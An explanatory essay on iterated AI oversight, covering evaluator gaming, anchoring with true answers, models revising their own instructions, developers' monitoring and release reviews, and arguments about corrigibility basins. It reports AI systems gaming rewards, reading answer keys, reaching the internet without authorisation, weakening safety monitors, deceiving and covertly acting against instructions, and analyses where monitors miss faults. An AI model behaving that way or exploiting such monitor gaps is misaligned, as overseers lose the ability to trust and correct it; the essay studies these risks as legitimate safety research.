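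Freezing the evaluator was not a reliable remedy either, because accuracy peaked and then declined with two of the frozen evaluators. Frozen votes are harder to exploit than a frozen evaluator because a stored answer stays the same whatever the solution says, whereas a solution's wording can sway an evaluator that reads it.

The remedy that worked was showing the evaluator the true answers to a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run when that share was 10%, and declined only slightly when it was 1%.

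While solving a problem, the model has no information about whether the evaluator will have one of these true answers, so it cannot limit its tricks to problems where the evaluator lacks one. Rentschler and Roberts think the true answers also keep the evaluator's notion of correctness stable.

The form of the reward may help explain why 1% was nearly enough. The reward is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes", so a confident rejection lowers it sharply. Suppose a persuasive phrase raises that probability from 90% to 99% when the evaluator lacks the true answer. The reward rises by about 0.095. If the evaluator has the true answer and the probability drops from 90% to 0.01%, the reward falls by about 9.1, which cancels the gains from about 95 other problems.

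A model that gives wrong answers and approves them can be at a fixed point if there is no anchor, because the next round doesn't penalise those answers. An anchor penalises some of them, so the model is no longer at a fixed point. An anchor can therefore remove the settled but unsafe outcome in the earlier example, where two unsafe models stayed trusted by approving each other.

An anchor can also reveal that a whole evaluation is unsound. One of Wahi's test suites accidentally included a case that no honest analysis could pass, because its reference answer was nonsense. Some agents passed all 47 cases, including that one, because they had found the answer key in saved files. Without access to files, the agent passed 68.1% of the cases. Wahi now includes impossible cases on purpose, so that a perfect score suggests the evaluation is unsound.

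Which cases the anchor covers also matters. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that, in majority-vote training, supplying true answers for selected questions where the vote was wrong greatly reduced the collapse. Selecting those questions required knowing which votes were wrong, so the test shows how much well-chosen answers could help but doesn't provide a way to choose them.

An anchor can correct only the faults that appear in the cases it covers. In school maths, answers are easy to obtain and certain, and a trick that works on one problem tends to work on others. For safety, developers would need cases in which they know whether a model is deceiving them. The cases they can check may also differ from the ones that matter, and a capable model might learn to recognise which cases can be checked.

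### Chains of teachers

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried a simple version of iterated oversight in their work on weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. On chess puzzles, training a chain of models, each on labels from a slightly smaller one, worked better than training the largest model directly on the smallest one's labels.

Two 2026 studies of such chains reached opposite results. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (*Trust Functions*, 2026) trained a small network to predict, from a teacher's internal activity as it produced a label, whether that label was correct. They kept the labels the network rated most likely to be correct, trained a student on them and made that student the next teacher. The gains built up along the chain, and as the students grew larger, the chain did better than training directly from the original weak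 teacher.

In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) had students attempt maths problems and a teacher score each token. At its best, every student beat its weaker teacher. But every chain of intermediate teachers produced a worse final student than direct training from the smallest teacher, even though the intermediate teachers had higher scores than the smallest one. When teachers had equal scores, the smaller one taught better. A teacher's test score therefore did not reliably predict how well it would supervise.

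The studies used different training methods, which may explain why their results disagree. They also differed in how much outside information entered the chain. Uzunoğlu and colleagues filtered labels with a network trained on examples with known answers, and it became less reliable when the task format changed. In the chains that Bao and colleagues tested, the first teacher had trained on true answers and the later ones learned only from other models.

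Both studies measured accuracy rather than safety, and the difference matters. A student that outperforms its teacher at maths has corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. But if the labels described safe behaviour, a student that departed from them might be correcting the teacher or disregarding it, and a developer with no correct answers to check against could not tell which.

### Models that revise their own instructions

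In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models from 2024 and 2025 rewrite their own standing instructions, but not their weights, without any outside evaluator. Each model started with no instructions, drafted some, tried them in test conversations, and then either adopted a draft or declared that it had finished. Stroganov asked the model to improve itself in some runs, asked it to make itself happier in others, and gave it no goal in the rest. There were 54 runs, three for each combination of model and goal, and most had a limit of 20 rounds.

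For five of the models, Stroganov also tested some of the instruction changes from the runs about improvement. In each test, the model answered the same question under its old and new instructions, and a copy of the model with the old instructions judged the answers blind. If the copy's preference changed when the answers were shown in the opposite order, Stroganov counted the result as no clear difference.

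| Model | Runs in which it declared itself finished | Drafts it rejected | New answer better / old answer better / no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

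Whether a run stopped depended mostly on the model, though the goal mattered more for some models than others. Grok-4 finished every run except the three in which it was supposed to improve itself, and GPT-5.1 always finished when it had no goal but never when the goal was happiness. If the same holds for iterated oversight, the choice of seed could determine whether the process settles.

However, a model declaring itself finished is different from it reaching a fixed point. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds, and it never stopped on its own. Typically, about 30% of the words in its instructions were new each round. The judge found no clear difference between old and new answers in any of the 20 comparisons, so the behaviour had apparently settled while the wording kept changing. The changes GPT-5.1 accepted made its answers worse more often than better. Most of the improvements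 in the Claude models came from their first set of instructions. Of their six later changes, two made the answers better, two made them worse and two made no clear difference.

This study came closest to measuring safety, because it tracked the values in the instructions. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred across all six models, and the core values persisted even in the run of 101 rounds. Stroganov also looked for words about deception, domination and seeking power in the 134 sets of instructions that models wrote without a goal, and found none. But the search checked only the wording of the instructions and didn't test the models' behavior, and a model that intended to deceive its overseers would have good reason to leave such words out.

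## What AI developers' use of models to check models shows

AI developers already run parts of this loop on their own models. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, September 2026). Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

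The ratings behind these figures came from Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and models carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated they were. An evaluator equally generous in both months would still have found a steep rise. The 26% is less certain, because it depends on where the evaluator drew the line between leading a task and collaborating on it. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations enough internal access to monitor figures like this one.

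### What models check and what people check

Anthropic has automated much of the checking as well. One system examines agents' actions before they happen. In August it covered more than a billion decisions and blocked over 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system goes through transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for a closer look. People read only the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000 of those flagged, and they depend on the automated system to pick the right ones.

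Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's overall assessment of misalignment risk, which covers Claude Mythos 5 among other models. METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, similarly had an AI system review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR's confidence that these results were not misleading rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist.

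Models seem to be much worse at designing checks than at running them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits the experiments on automated alignment research, in which agents did best with evaluators that people had already built. For now, people probably still decide what to check for.

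### OpenAI's review before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff, and public release. To move from one stage to the next, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and the safeguards around it. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI does not think it can rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. At that stage, it trains its most advanced models without internet access and monitors all their output.

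*Securing our frontier model training environment* also explains that OpenAI tests this containment by having its strongest models try to break out of it. This is a sensible job for a model that nobody fully trusts, because engineers can confirm any way out it finds and close it. If the model finds nothing, they learn less, because a more capable model might succeed where this one failed, and a deceptive one might not report everything it found.

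Before staff can use a new model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. In some tests, OpenAI checks for specific faults, such as bypassing security restrictions. In others, it replays records of past work in Codex, its coding assistant, to measure how the new model tends to behave. Before public release, OpenAI runs more of these evaluations, attacks the model with an automated system, and reviews the monitoring alerts raised during staff use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

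An internal safety advisory group can examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested delays to models on two occasions.

None of this proves that a model is safe, and OpenAI does not claim that it does. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It treats a full safety case, a structured argument like those used in aviation, as a goal to work towards. One difficulty it cites is that new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. An argument that worked for one model may therefore fail for its successor, whereas a proof by induction would need an argument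 that works for every round.

### The size of a step

The difficulty of each round depends partly on how much more capable the new model is than the model that helps check it. METR measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. If a developer released a model every 3.6 months and used the previous one to check it, the checker would have about half the time horizon of the model it was checking.

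The size of the step from one model to the next varies a lot. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Even if the five-hour figure were exact, the step could have been anything from almost no change to a thirteenfold increase. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after the one for Claude Mythos 5.1, and judged the newer model's research abilities to be equal to the older one's or slightly better.

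These time horizons cannot be used to calculate a success rate for oversight, because they do not convert into the game ratings that Engels and colleagues used. They also mostly describe tasks with checkable answers. If models' judgement improves more slowly than their coding, as METR's tests of evaluation design suggest it might, the gap between what a new model can do and what its predecessor can assess could widen even if releases come at a steady pace.

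The pace may not be steady either. METR concluded in November that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Faster progress means larger steps, more steps each year, or both.

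### Faults that developers caught

Alignment tests worked as intended in at least one recent case. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because the model fell short of company standards in the tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

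OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It may well have fixed the faults, but passing the evaluation does not prove that it did, because each new attempt gives the evaluator another chance to make a mistake. Suppose an evaluator wrongly passes one unsafe model in ten, and a developer keeps submitting unsafe candidates until one passes. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that one has passed is 10% after one attempt, 27% after three and 65% after ten. The chance could be higher if the developer trained each candidate to do better on the tests that the last one failed.

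Monitoring has caught faults during training too. On 20 September a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but this does not shorten the time people take to decide to give the order.

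Anthropic's incidents in the same period are harder to credit to its checks. In security tests that summer, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, and in the first three cases it reported, a misconfigured environment had connected the models to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models that it had described in earlier system cards: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

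So Anthropic's evaluations had found the faults, and the models were still in use. Better detection would not have helped much. The mistake was closer to that of the evaluator that knew about the $500 purchases in the office-supplies example and allowed them. But Anthropic may have been right that the faults were tolerable with the safeguards on.

Because of the break-ins, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The break-ins gave it real-world evidence to check its estimate against, but a developer can't count on getting such evidence before something worse happens.

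### Faults that nobody caught

A record of caught faults leaves out the ones that got through. If a monitor finds 100 bad transcripts in a week, there could have been 101 or 10,000. To estimate the rest, people would have to read a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor passed, and be able to recognise a bad one. If they read 3,000 and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 of the passed transcripts was bad. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million clean transcripts.

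Serious faults can be rarer than that. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to identify four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*). Reading transcripts at random would almost certainly have missed them. The search could work because Anthropic knew what it was looking for, and a scan for internet access would not turn up a model that quietly did poor safety research. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, so these failures were not independent.

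Developers can also plant known faults and count how many the monitors find, but this measures the detection rate only for the kinds of fault they thought to plant. A low number of alerts is reassuring only if the monitor was working properly. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI had disclosed cases of agents weakening its safety monitoring.

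Anthropic's argument that its current models have no severe hidden misalignment rests partly on the good record of earlier Claude models. That record is only as reliable as the search for faults in those models. In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic cautions that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

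Outside reviewers could supply an anchor, but so far they have worked under restrictions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other researchers can't check how METR weighed it.

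It is even harder to tell from these records where the process is heading. If developers find fewer faults in each new model, the models may be getting safer, or the evaluators may be getting worse at finding faults. To tell which, developers would have to follow particular faults through several generations of models, using tests that the models had no part in changing. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* finds little evidence so far of faults being repaired across successive models.

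The survey describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that did follow a fault in this way. Contaminated test tasks led a self-modifying agent to add a standing instruction to skip a routine security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on clean tasks. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one would have seen the fault appear once and then found nothing new.

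## Arguments over whether later generations correct earlier errors

Roesner and Kohno's agent kept passing on its bad instruction because nothing in the process led a later version to question it. Some researchers expect future systems to know that their developers want such faults fixed, and to help fix them. Iterated oversight could then start from an imperfect seed and still end well. Critics expect the same process to remove the visible faults and leave the dangerous ones. Nobody has built these systems, so both sides argue largely from analogy and from the behaviour of weaker models.

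### The case for a basin

Much of the debate goes back to Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017). An AI system is corrigible in the broad sense if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and in control, and makes sure that later systems do the same.

Most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. An agent with a slightly wrong idea of what people want would therefore pass the error on, and its successors might add errors of their own. A corrigible agent would prefer successors that share the overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't know exactly what those are. For example, an assistant may be unsure whether its user would rather save time or money, but it can be confident that the user would want the next version to know which. Christiano concludes that nearby starting points all lead to the same basin of attraction.

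Christiano compares a series of AI systems designing one another to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble to one side does no harm. The alternative is a balance beam, where any stumble means a fall. In the linear model of carried-over error, the ravine is a region where less than all of each error carries over to the next round.

The argument requires corrigibility to be fairly easy to learn, and Christiano thinks it is. A system needs only a rough model of people to predict that they want a robot to shut down when they press its off button, or that they don't want it to lie. Recognising that a plan would mislead someone should also be easier than inventing the plan. A system that cooperates only because its long-term goals resemble its user's is more fragile, since a slight difference in goals could make the two adversaries.

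If Christiano's argument holds, corrigibility could be the property that iterated oversight preserves from one generation to the next. Values might drift as systems became more capable, but each system would try to correct the drift unless it was large enough to destroy corrigibility. Christiano describes the argument as informal and concedes that some small changes to a mind would make it lose corrigibility. Developers would have to build systems whose likely successors remain corrigible. A system that learned corrigibility in training might also lose it in unfamiliar situations.

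### The Basin of Good Deference

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, extends the idea to a case where people leave AI systems to do almost all the work of building their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions. Corrigibility alone would not be enough for this, because a system that sincerely wants to help could still choose a poor line of research, or build a more capable successor before anyone knew how to make it safe.

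Greenblatt and Stastny say that AI systems are in a "Basin of Good Deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, without causing a catastrophe or building something that does. Wisdom here includes sound judgement on questions where feedback is poor or absent. People can fill some gaps at first. For example, if the systems were reliable at everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices until a later generation was ready.

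Keeping systems in the basin takes work beyond making them more capable. Greenblatt and Stastny call the ratio of this extra work to capabilities research the "deference-goodness tax". If reaching some level of capability takes six months and the tax is 50%, staying in the basin takes another three months with the same resources, and a rival that skips the extra work reaches that level three months earlier. The extra work could be negligible or ten times the capabilities research. Greenblatt and Stastny expect the tax to become small eventually, partly because they think plentiful AI labour helps this work more than it helps capabilities research. The systems might also gain time, for example by helping to arrange agreements with rivals.

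Greenblatt and Stastny put the chance that the systems manage these risks successfully at over 90%, given a good start and a modest lead, such as a month. The figure is their own judgement, and they write it with a question mark. They assume that developers have separately ensured that the first systems are not scheming, which they say is a large part of the difficulty. They also assume that nothing else makes behavioural tests badly misleading, such as tampered training data or a system that acts differently because it recognises a test. If developers had a 50% chance of a good start and then a 90% chance of success, the chance of both would be 45%.

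Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but they say it is unclear how it works, how easy it is to enter and whether it is real. They also do not know what standard the first systems must meet. They suggest aiming for the judgement and research ability of top human experts, and handing over soon after systems reach the minimum capability for the job, because they expect more capable systems to be more likely to scheme and harder to oversee.

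### Whether oversight keeps pace

Clymer (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, argues that no generation has to manage a large jump in capability. The essay responds to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Clymer reads it, the book's main argument is that nobody can predict what AI will do once it has far more power and options than it had in training. Clymer thinks developers can replace that one leap with many small steps.

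Clymer describes a "basin of instruction following", in which partly aligned systems build better aligned ones. Suppose developers can trust agents with research projects that would take an expert 12 months. They ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month projects. That system then builds one that people can trust in other fields, such as diplomacy, and so on. Each task has to be within the agents' reach, so building the 24-month system must itself be a 12-month project. Clymer suggests that the weaker agents could supervise the stronger one by working together in large numbers to grade it, or by training it on questions whose answers only they can see, such as forecasts of events that have already happened.

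One worry is that many small steps add up to the same leap. Clymer replies that the labour available for oversight grows with capability. As AI systems do more work, that work becomes harder for people to evaluate, but the systems also put more labour into evaluating it.

More labour reduces error only if the reviewers make different mistakes, but copies of one model may all overlook the same flaw. The historical forecasts avoid this problem because they can be checked against what happened. Developers have no similarly reliable record of which past models were secretly misaligned.

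Vaniver, a commenter on Clymer's essay, objects that each step may lose something. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving a step, it has about an 82% chance of surviving ten and a 50% chance of surviving 34. This calculation treats every loss as permanent, which believers in a basin deny. Suppose a sound system has a 2% chance of producing a faulty successor, but a faulty system has a 90% chance of producing a sound one. The chance that the current system is faulty then settles at about 2%, however many steps there are. The 98% figure therefore matters much less than whether a faulty system would help to repair the fault.

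Vaniver doubts that learning to fix one kind of fault helps an overseer fix the next. An overseer that has stopped inventing facts is not much better at dealing with flattery, and new capabilities may bring new kinds of fault. Vaniver compares this to computer security, where engineers patch holes while new features open others, so the number of holes does not steadily fall to zero.

### Lake tests and ocean storms

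Jeremy Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) that the image of a basin makes an ordinary engineering process sound more dependable than it is. In this process, developers repeatedly test a system, find a problem, work out its cause and design a fix. A corrigible AI makes the process safer because it does not resist. But the process relies on visible problems, and Gillen expects developers to run out of these quickly while the worst problems remain.

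Gillen imagines a shipbuilder who must promise that a new kind of cargo ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but can test it only on a lake. The tests reveal leaks and drag, which the builder fixes, but they cannot reproduce the storm. The builder therefore has to estimate the force of the largest waves, calculate how strong each part must be, and allow for salt and rust. A builder who only changed the design until the lake tests went well would have little reason to trust the ship at sea.

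Gillen describes faults that might surface only after an AI system has helped with, say, ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims. One system may behave well out of habit until it examines the habit and finds that it doesn't endorse it. Another may defer to an imagined overseer only on matters where it thinks the overseer knows more, so it gradually stops deferring as it learns. Even when a fault shows up early, developers can train the bad behaviour away without learning whether they have removed its cause.

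Gillen thinks a corrigible system that tried to warn its developers would be guessing about its future self, much as they are. One commenter asks why a system could not notice a fault as it develops and report it at once. Gillen accepts that this could work for gradual changes, such as a growing awareness that the overseer knows less, but expects many changes of mind to be too fast. A commenter replies that people often keep a habit long after they stop endorsing it, and that they tend to leave a religion in stages. Gillen accepts the comparison with religion, but adds that doubts can build up unacknowledged before a sudden change.

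Another commenter argues that Gillen's loop need not stop making progress, because the AI can do more of the work as it becomes more capable, and people and AI together only have to make progress on average. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* also argues that some agents designed to learn human values will converge to full alignment if they start close enough to it. Gillen agrees that some nearly aligned systems would correct themselves, but answers that the problem is the errors a system would still endorse after thinking them through, not the amount of work.

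Gillen considers this route to advanced AI almost certain to fail. Gillen reached that estimate by imagining, for several possible designs, all the flaws that could pass every test and appear later, and admits that a search for flaws can exaggerate them. The ship analogy supports the more modest conclusion that good test results are weak evidence about conditions nobody knows how to model. Shipbuilders build ships that survive storms because they understand waves and can test the parts separately. Gillen would like AI developers to pause until they have designs they can understand in a similar way.

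The argument changed the mind of Max Harms, who in 2024 had proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal and had relied on the basin to allow recovery if the AI fell slightly short. Harms now thinks that two systems can be almost equally corrigible but work very differently, so a small improvement may require a new architecture, and a change that large could take the system out of the basin. Harms also expects useful feedback to disappear early unless developers first acquire a much better theory of how minds work.

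Harms also withdrew the mathematical definition of the goal. It rewarded an AI for giving people power, measured against a baseline, so the AI could raise its score by making the baseline worse. The best way to do this was to ruin the world whenever a person's actions matched their real values, as they normally do. Other researchers who read the proposal had apparently missed the error too. Harms still prefers corrigibility to human values as a target, because a near miss seems easier to recover from.

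### A judge who cannot grade the work

Yudkowsky doubts that the process can begin. In an online exchange with Clymer, he asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones. Suppose a charity wrongly believes that advanced AI is decades away, and its judges always give prizes to essays that reassure them. An AI trained on their verdicts would learn to reassure them too. In the comments on Clymer's essay, Vaniver recalls an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because the people grading it could not see the difference.

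Clymer replied to Yudkowsky that developers should train an AI to improve its opinions as a careful researcher would, rather than to repeat the developers' present opinions, and should check this by watching how it responds to new evidence. A system that could faithfully reproduce three months of a trusted researcher's work might build one that could reproduce six months, and later successors might eventually reproduce decades. When the steps are this small, Clymer thinks the main danger at each one is a successor that only pretends to be faithful. People would have to prevent this pretence in the first systems, which would then try to prevent it in their successors.

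This replaces the problem of judging research with that of detecting pretence. Another participant asked how developers would know they had solved it, since training against a warning sign may remove the sign and leave the deception. Clymer suggested training against one detection method and checking the results with another. A model that has learned to fool the first detector may still set off the second, if the two do not depend on the same clue. The second detector would remain an independent check only as long as nobody trained against it or used its results to select models.

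As Wei Dai (2022) points out in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, the overseer's own values may also be distorted. The overseer might be morally dogmatic, for example, or prefer advisers who never disagree, and a corrigible AI would still defer to that overseer. A good outcome then seems to require a second basin of attraction, in which people working with AI correct their own values. If that basin exists, it should also help systems that learn human values directly, so corrigibility would lose some of its advantage over such systems.

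Demski, commenting on Wei Dai's essay, guesses that both basins are broad if people are careful enough, though thin in some directions and thick in others. A careful system would search its own reasoning for mistakes, using its best current idea of what counts as a mistake. It could remove mistakes faster than it made them, because general principles of good reasoning are harder to get wrong than specific values and people can see which principles work in practice. Wei Dai replied by asking how likely humanity was to be that careful, when by a generous estimate the equivalent of three people worked full time on the relevant questions.

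### Errors without scheming

Most of these objections concern systems whose goals come to differ from their overseers' goals. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that a convincing but mistaken assessment could lead a developer to release a misaligned model even if no agent tried to sabotage the research.

The problem starts with what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria for success. Some are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but on the hard ones human judgement is systematically wrong. Having many people review the same work tends to cancel out random mistakes, but not mistakes that most reviewers share. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, so consulting more of them would not have corrected the error.

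Alignment research has many tasks of this kind because developers cannot safely put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does. They have to measure something else, such as its answers on an honesty test, and then judge how well the result predicts the model's behaviour when it could cause such harm.

Training on human approval also raises the share of remaining errors that reviewers miss. Suppose a batch of research contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 82 errors and miss 18. If training on their feedback then eliminates 90% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, the next batch has 9 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. Reviewers now catch about 9 errors and miss about 10, almost all of them subtle. The work has improved, but by less than it seems to the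 reviewers, because the number of errors they catch has fallen by 89% and the number they miss by only 45%.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent names the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. If agents later design the measures that other agents optimise, a flaw in one measure will spread to all the research that uses it. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to review properly, and some of their arguments may be too unfamiliar for people to follow.

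Science often recovers from shared mistakes because later experiments expose them, as they eventually did with the aether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot count on this, because the event that exposes an overconfident assessment may be the release of a dangerous model. They conclude that agents have to perform alignment research tasks reliably the first time. This may be too strong for the early rounds, when failures are more likely to be survivable. Anthropic, for instance, raised its risk estimate after its models broke into real systems. The conclusion is much harder to dismiss for later rounds, when a single failure could be unrecoverable.

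### Ten papers with one assumption

Errors can also enter when developers combine results that are individually sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N writes ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong, and a developer who counts them as independent evidence will be overconfident.

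A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the degree of overconfidence. Suppose that before reading the papers, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the new model is scheming. Each paper reports one test, which a model that is not scheming always passes. If the papers' shared theory is right, a scheming model passes each test half the time, independently of the others. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes every test.

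Taken alone, each test gives a scheming model a 55% chance of passing (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1). A developer who treats the ten as independent multiplies 0.55 by itself ten times and gets about 0.25%. The correct figure is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 10.1%, because the tests fail together when the theory is wrong. Bayes' rule turns these figures into the chance that a model which has passed every test is scheming:

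| Tests passed | If the developer assumes independence | Allowing for the shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00016% | 2.4% |

After ten tests, the developer who assumes independence underestimates the risk by a factor of almost 40. After 20, the factor is about 15,000, although the second ten tests provided almost no new information. Evidence that the theory was right would be far more useful than more tests. If it cut the chance that the theory was wrong from 10% to 1%, the risk after ten tests would fall from 2.5% to about 0.3%.

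Interval analysis also ignores the links between quantities, but this only widens the range it gives, because it allows for every combination of their values. Assuming independence instead treats some combinations, such as ten tests failing together, as very unlikely without any evidence that they are. The probabilistic counterpart of interval analysis would allow for every possible link between the tests. A scheming model can't be more likely to pass all ten than to pass any one of them, so its chance of passing all ten is at most 55%, and the risk is at most 12.1%. This bound is safe to use, but it gives ten papers no more weight than one.

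Developers therefore have to find out how their evidence is connected. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how uncertain claims depend on one another, which some specialists already recommend for safety cases. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new results that people can check. If an agent instead chose the most important existing papers, people would have to trust its choice. Some links exist only among groups of three or more papers, so comparing papers in pairs can miss them. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it could not becomes unreliable at once.

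### Where the two sides part

Christiano's argument and its successors depend on each round removing more error than it adds, at least for errors that could lead to disaster. Developers could test this by planting a small, known fault in a model and letting it help build a successor without telling it about the fault. They would then measure the fault over several generations with a test that none of the models had helped design. If the fault shrank, that would support Christiano's argument. The experiment would have to include long independent projects and major redesigns, because Gillen expects corrigibility to fail under those conditions. A fault that faded at first and returned after a redesign would be strong evidence against the basin of attraction that Christiano proposes. Even a good result would leave some doubt, because a fault that researchers know how to plant may be easy for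 models to recognise.

The two sides also disagree about whether an evaluator can find its own faults. If it can't, further rounds may only bring the models closer to its bias, as happened with the fixed verifiers. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of research papers and another team uses agents to help find them. They also suggest testing agents on completed research projects whose results came out too late to be in their training data, so that only people know the right answer. The trend as agents improve would be more informative than any single score. If reviewers and their assistants found a steady or growing share of the errors as the agents on both sides improved, that would support Clymer's claim that oversight keeps pace. A falling share would support Bowkis and colleagues, especially if reviewers became no less confident.

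Both arguments also depend on what the initial systems are like. Greenblatt and Stastny begin with systems that are not scheming, and Clymer needs agents that follow instructions on year-long research projects even when they think nobody is checking closely. Clymer leaves open whether training will produce such agents. In 2025 tests discussed in the comments on the essay, OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini sometimes took covert actions against their instructions, and extra training reduced this behaviour without eliminating it. Clymer thinks that misconduct this rare is less worrying than consistent scheming, partly because models that rarely scheme tend to report one another. A researcher who worked on the tests agreed that the models did not scheme consistently, but replied that even a rate of zero would not prove the problem solved.

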